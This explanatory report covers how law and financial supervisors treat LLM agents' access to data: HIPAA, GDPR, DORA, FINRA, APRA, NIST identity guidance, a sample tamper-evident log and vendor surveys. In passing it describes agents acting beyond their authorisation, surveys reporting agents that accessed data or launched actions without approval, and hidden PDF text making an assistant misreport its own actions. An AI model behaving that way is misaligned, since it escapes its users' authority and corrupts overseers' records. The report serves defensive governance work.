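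Even if we knew the true number of faults, we couldn't calculate the share of actions that fail. OpenClaw's script fault matters only if someone changes a script between the approval and the run. That could happen every day at a company under attack, but never in a million approved runs at another. Santos-Grueiro therefore doesn't estimate a general failure rate from the advisories.

Severity scores measure how bad a flaw could be, not how often it causes harm. They also depend on judgment. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click a link, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because it classed the attack as needing no user action.

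Asana's figure of about 1,000 customers probably counts the companies that used the connector, not those whose data was seen by another company, because Asana notified every customer with a user who had used it. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's data. On the public evidence, anywhere from none to all of those customers could have had a real leak.

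## What regulators require and what firms report

After a leak, a regulator may ask the bank who opened the shipping firm's default memo, for whom and under what permission. Published incident reports don't contain that information, so the bank needs its own evidence. It could produce the prompt that stated the rule, a record of an enforcement point refusing a request, or a log that links the user, the agent, the permission and the action. Most of the laws that apply were written before language-model agents existed, so judging how much weight each kind of evidence would carry is partly guesswork.

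### What the laws require

Suppose a billing clerk at a US hospital asks an agent to check a patient's invoice. HIPAA, the US law on health records, requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit the information it uses to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The hospital must also identify which groups of staff need which kinds of information, and make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. The invoice check may need treatment dates and codes, but probably not the doctor's notes. HIPAA exempts information that a health care provider requests or receives for treatment from the minimum necessary requirement, but this exemption doesn't cover the invoice check.

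HIPAA's security rules for electronic records require technical controls that limit access to "persons or software programs" with access rights. This wording fits LLM agents well, although regulators wrote it long before language models existed. The rules also require a way to "record and examine" activity in systems that hold health information, so a hospital that collects logs but never examines them meets only part of the requirement.

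The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers information about people. It applies to a copy of a director's passport in the loan file, but not to most of the shipping firm's accounts. Under purpose limitation, the bank must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation restricts the data to what is necessary for the purpose. A summary of the firm's finances doesn't require the passport, so the assistant shouldn't receive it. The bank must also be able to show that it complies.

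DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to limit access to what legitimate and approved activities need. More detailed rules under DORA require firms to:

- apply the need-to-know and least-privilege principles;
- limit shared accounts as far as possible, and be able to identify the user behind every action;
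- withdraw access "without undue delay" when someone no longer needs it;
- review access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

A six-monthly review would be far too slow to catch the manager's change at eleven o'clock, so the duty to withdraw access matters more for the analyst's email. The rules don't define "undue delay" in hours, so it's open to argument whether a search index complies if it takes a day to drop a removed permission.

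The EU's AI Act adds logging duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The loan-file assistant is probably not high-risk, since its client is a company, but it might be if it assessed mortgage applicants.

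### What financial supervisors expect

FINRA oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the risk of an agent acting beyond what its user authorised or intended, and warns that long chains of steps can make an agent's actions hard to trace. The report also found that FINRA's members most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, which is what the analyst asked for.

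FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, including the rule that requires a reasonably designed system of supervision. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access, track and restrict their actions, and decide where a person should step in. For generative AI in general, it suggests logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. A firm that ignored these suggestions wouldn't break a rule by that alone, but it might find it hard to show that its supervision was reasonable.

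Australia's financial supervisor, APRA, was more critical. In late 2025, it examined how selected large banks, insurers and pension funds used AI, and found that their identity and access management had not yet adjusted to agents (APRA, 2026). It also found that, where staff used AI tools outside approved controls, firms in many cases relied mainly on written policy or checks after the event rather than "enforceable technical restrictions". The second criticism was about employees, but it applies at least as well to an agent whose only restriction is a sentence in its prompt.

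APRA expects firms to have strong controls over privileged accounts and the work of autonomous agents. It also expects continuous monitoring, in proportion to how critical the use is, because occasional checks on samples don't suit systems whose behaviour can change. Few of the firms' contracts with AI suppliers covered audit rights or notice of incidents. Such terms would have mattered to a customer of Asana's connector.

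When APRA published the letter on 30 April 2026, it said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". But in the letter, APRA warned of stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement for firms that do not manage the risks adequately.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's general rules require firms to keep orderly records, sufficient for the regulator to monitor their compliance. The senior managers regime also makes named managers responsible for particular parts of the business. A British bank should therefore be able to show what the credit assistant did and name the manager responsible for it.

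### Which evidence would satisfy each duty

HIPAA, the GDPR and DORA contain no rules about prompts or tool calls, so the judgments in this table are inferences from the laws' wording and the supervisors' guidance, not settled law.

| Duty | Rule in the prompt | Refusal by an enforcement point | Log of user, agent, permission and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA: minimum necessary | Weak support | Strong | Shows what the agent opened |
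| HIPAA: audit controls | None | Useful only if logged | Essential, and someone must review it |
| GDPR: purpose limitation | Weak support | Strong if software can establish the purpose | Needed to show the purpose of each access |
| GDPR: data minimisation | Weak support | Strong | Shows how much data the agent received |
| DORA: access rights | Very weak | Strong | Needed to identify the user |
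| FINRA: supervision | Some support | Strong | Strong |
| APRA: control of agents | Very weak | Strong | Supports monitoring, but doesn't prevent anything |

A prompt shows what the bank told the model to do, but not whether the model did it. The GDPR requires protective measures appropriate to the state of the art and the cost. A regulator could reasonably ask why the bank relied on an instruction about outside email when its mail service could have checked the recipient's address.

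Relying on the prompt is easier to justify where no outside check is enough by itself, as when the assistant has to read the memo but must keep the estimate out of the summary. A clear instruction with good test results may then be the best evidence available. The GDPR also requires organisations to test their security measures regularly, so those results would be useful anyway.

Refusals also miss excessive access that is made up of permitted requests. The analyst may be entitled to open each of her 60 client files, and the file server would correctly allow each request. But if the assistant opened all 60 to answer a question about one ship, it would probably have used more than the minimum necessary. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this accumulated access as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. A log at least lets an auditor add up what the assistant read for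 each task.

### NIST's work on agent identity

These rules leave firms to decide how to identify an agent. NIST, the US standards institute, began a project on this in February 2026. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them and how to make its logs tamper-proof. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of an answer that combines several sources, and whether the user may see the combined answer. The project excludes retrieval-augmented generation, so it won't address outdated permissions in a search index.

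In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* criticised the common practice of giving an agent its user's login. It recommended that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that runs it. It also warned that approvals people give out of habit undermine accountability, so a log of such approvals would be weak evidence of consent.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidance on protecting access tokens, written for federal agencies and cloud providers. It covers how long tokens should last, how to revoke them and what to log. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack that NIST cites, in which foreign attackers forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. A service that checked only the signature would have accepted those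 tokens and logged the wrong person, so reliable audit records depend on keeping signing keys secure.

NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. They also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

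Private firms don't have to follow any of this. A supervisor could still use it as a benchmark for reasonable practice, but the detailed guide with worked examples has yet to appear. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre that runs the project, still listed it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

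### A log record for the loan file

As FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out, a log that shows only an employee's account doesn't reveal whether the employee or an agent acted. Surapani and colleagues list what a system has to establish for each tool call, including whose authority the agent is using, for what task, through which chain of delegation and with what limits. An adequate record of the assistant opening the memo could look like this:

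| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:14 | When did the check run? |
| User | analyst-4471, from a verified token | Whose authority was it? |
| Agent | credit-assistant, under its own identity | Which program made the call? |
| Model | Name and version | Which model chose the call? |
| Task | Request 88213: summarise the loan file and email it | What was it for? |
| Action | Read the default memo, version 7 | What did the agent do? |
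| Label | Confidential | How sensitive was the data? |
| Permission | Rule 12 (own clients only), client list version 305 | Why was it permitted? |
| Decision | Allowed by the file server | What did the check decide, and where? |
| Previous record | Fingerprint of the record before this one | Has anyone changed the log? |

This format is a suggestion, since none of the laws above prescribes one. The file server should write the record because it made the decision. If the assistant wrote it, hidden text in the surveyor's PDF could cause the assistant to misreport its own actions.

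The permission field is easy to leave out. Suppose an auditor compares the log with the current client list a month later. The shipping firm is no longer on the list, so the analyst would appear to have opened a file without permission. Version 305 of the list shows that she had permission at the time. If the assistant tried to send the email at noon, the mail service would write a second record under the same request number, showing a newer version of the list and a refusal.

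The last field makes tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find a different text with the same one. If *r*ₙ is the content of record *n* and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint of that record is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so editing record 50 also changes the fingerprint of every later record. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the bank should regularly store the latest fingerprint in a separate system.

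The record omits the memo's text because a log of every prompt and answer would duplicate the bank's confidential files and expose them to anyone who could read the log. Such a log would also be hard to reconcile with data minimisation. The prompt and output logs that FINRA suggests could go in a separate store with tighter access and an earlier deletion date, and an investigator could use the request number to find them when necessary.

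### What firms say they do

Two surveys from 2026 asked companies about such controls. One is the *2026 Identity Security Report* from Delinea, which sells software for managing access to sensitive systems. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports the other survey's results from IT and security leaders and from other employees, but doesn't give the number of respondents or the exact questions.

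The other survey, from October, covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* doesn't name a sponsor. The only executive it quotes works for Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between computer systems, so Illumio probably commissioned the survey. The descriptions below follow the article's wording, which may differ from the survey's questions.

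| Result | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Have a formal policy on the data AI tools and agents may access | 99.7% | Delinea |
| Check AI access against policy in real time | About 51% | Delinea |
| Detected the latest access outside an agent's scope as it happened | Under 20% | Delinea |
| Have no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ends | 42% | Delinea |
| Can always trace AI access to sensitive data to the person who authorised it | 36% | Delinea |
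| Claim visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% | October survey |
| Can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% | October survey |
| Name defining an agent's permitted actions as one of their two main controls | About 25% | October survey |

A company can have a general view of its agents without recording every action, so the 84% and 49% figures are consistent. At least 35% of respondents (84 − 49) claimed visibility but could not audit every action. Those companies could not reliably produce a record like the one for the loan file.

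The 51% may include companies whose real-time check is a second model that reads the prompt or an alert that someone sees later, rather than an enforcement point that refuses the call. It therefore doesn't measure how many companies enforce permissions. Similarly, the 42% doesn't show how well automatic removal works at the other companies. According to Help Net Security, some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials at once but need longer to end its session, and the agent may keep working in the meantime.

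In the October survey, three in four organisations reported at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter had an agent that accessed data it shouldn't have, and similar shares had one that connected to a system without approval or one that started an unapproved action. The three-in-four figure includes warning signs as well as actual problems, so it isn't an incident rate.

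Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara has a plausible explanation for why so few companies define an agent's permissions first. Companies can't easily know in advance what access a new agent will need, and they don't want to break a useful workflow. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but he says they rarely do.

Both vendors benefit if buyers conclude that their own controls are inadequate, and a sponsor can choose questions that make this likely. Respondents have the opposite incentive, since few security managers want to admit that they can't trace what their agents do. These biases may not cancel out. Companies that agree to answer a survey about AI security are also not a random sample, so the usual margin of error for 1,100 responses, about three percentage points, doesn't apply. In Delinea's survey, 99.7% of respondents reported having a formal policy, which suggests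 that they may be unusual, perhaps because the survey selected companies that already had AI programmes.

The surveys are better evidence that these gaps are common than of their exact size. Admissions of weakness, such as the 42% without automatic removal, are probably more trustworthy than claims of good control, because respondents gain nothing by admitting weakness. APRA's findings also suggest that the gaps are common. APRA had no product to sell and dealt with the firms directly, but it looked only at selected large firms in Australia and published no percentages. A bank that wants to know its own position could pick ten of its assistant's actions from last month and try to trace each one to a user, a permission and a decision.
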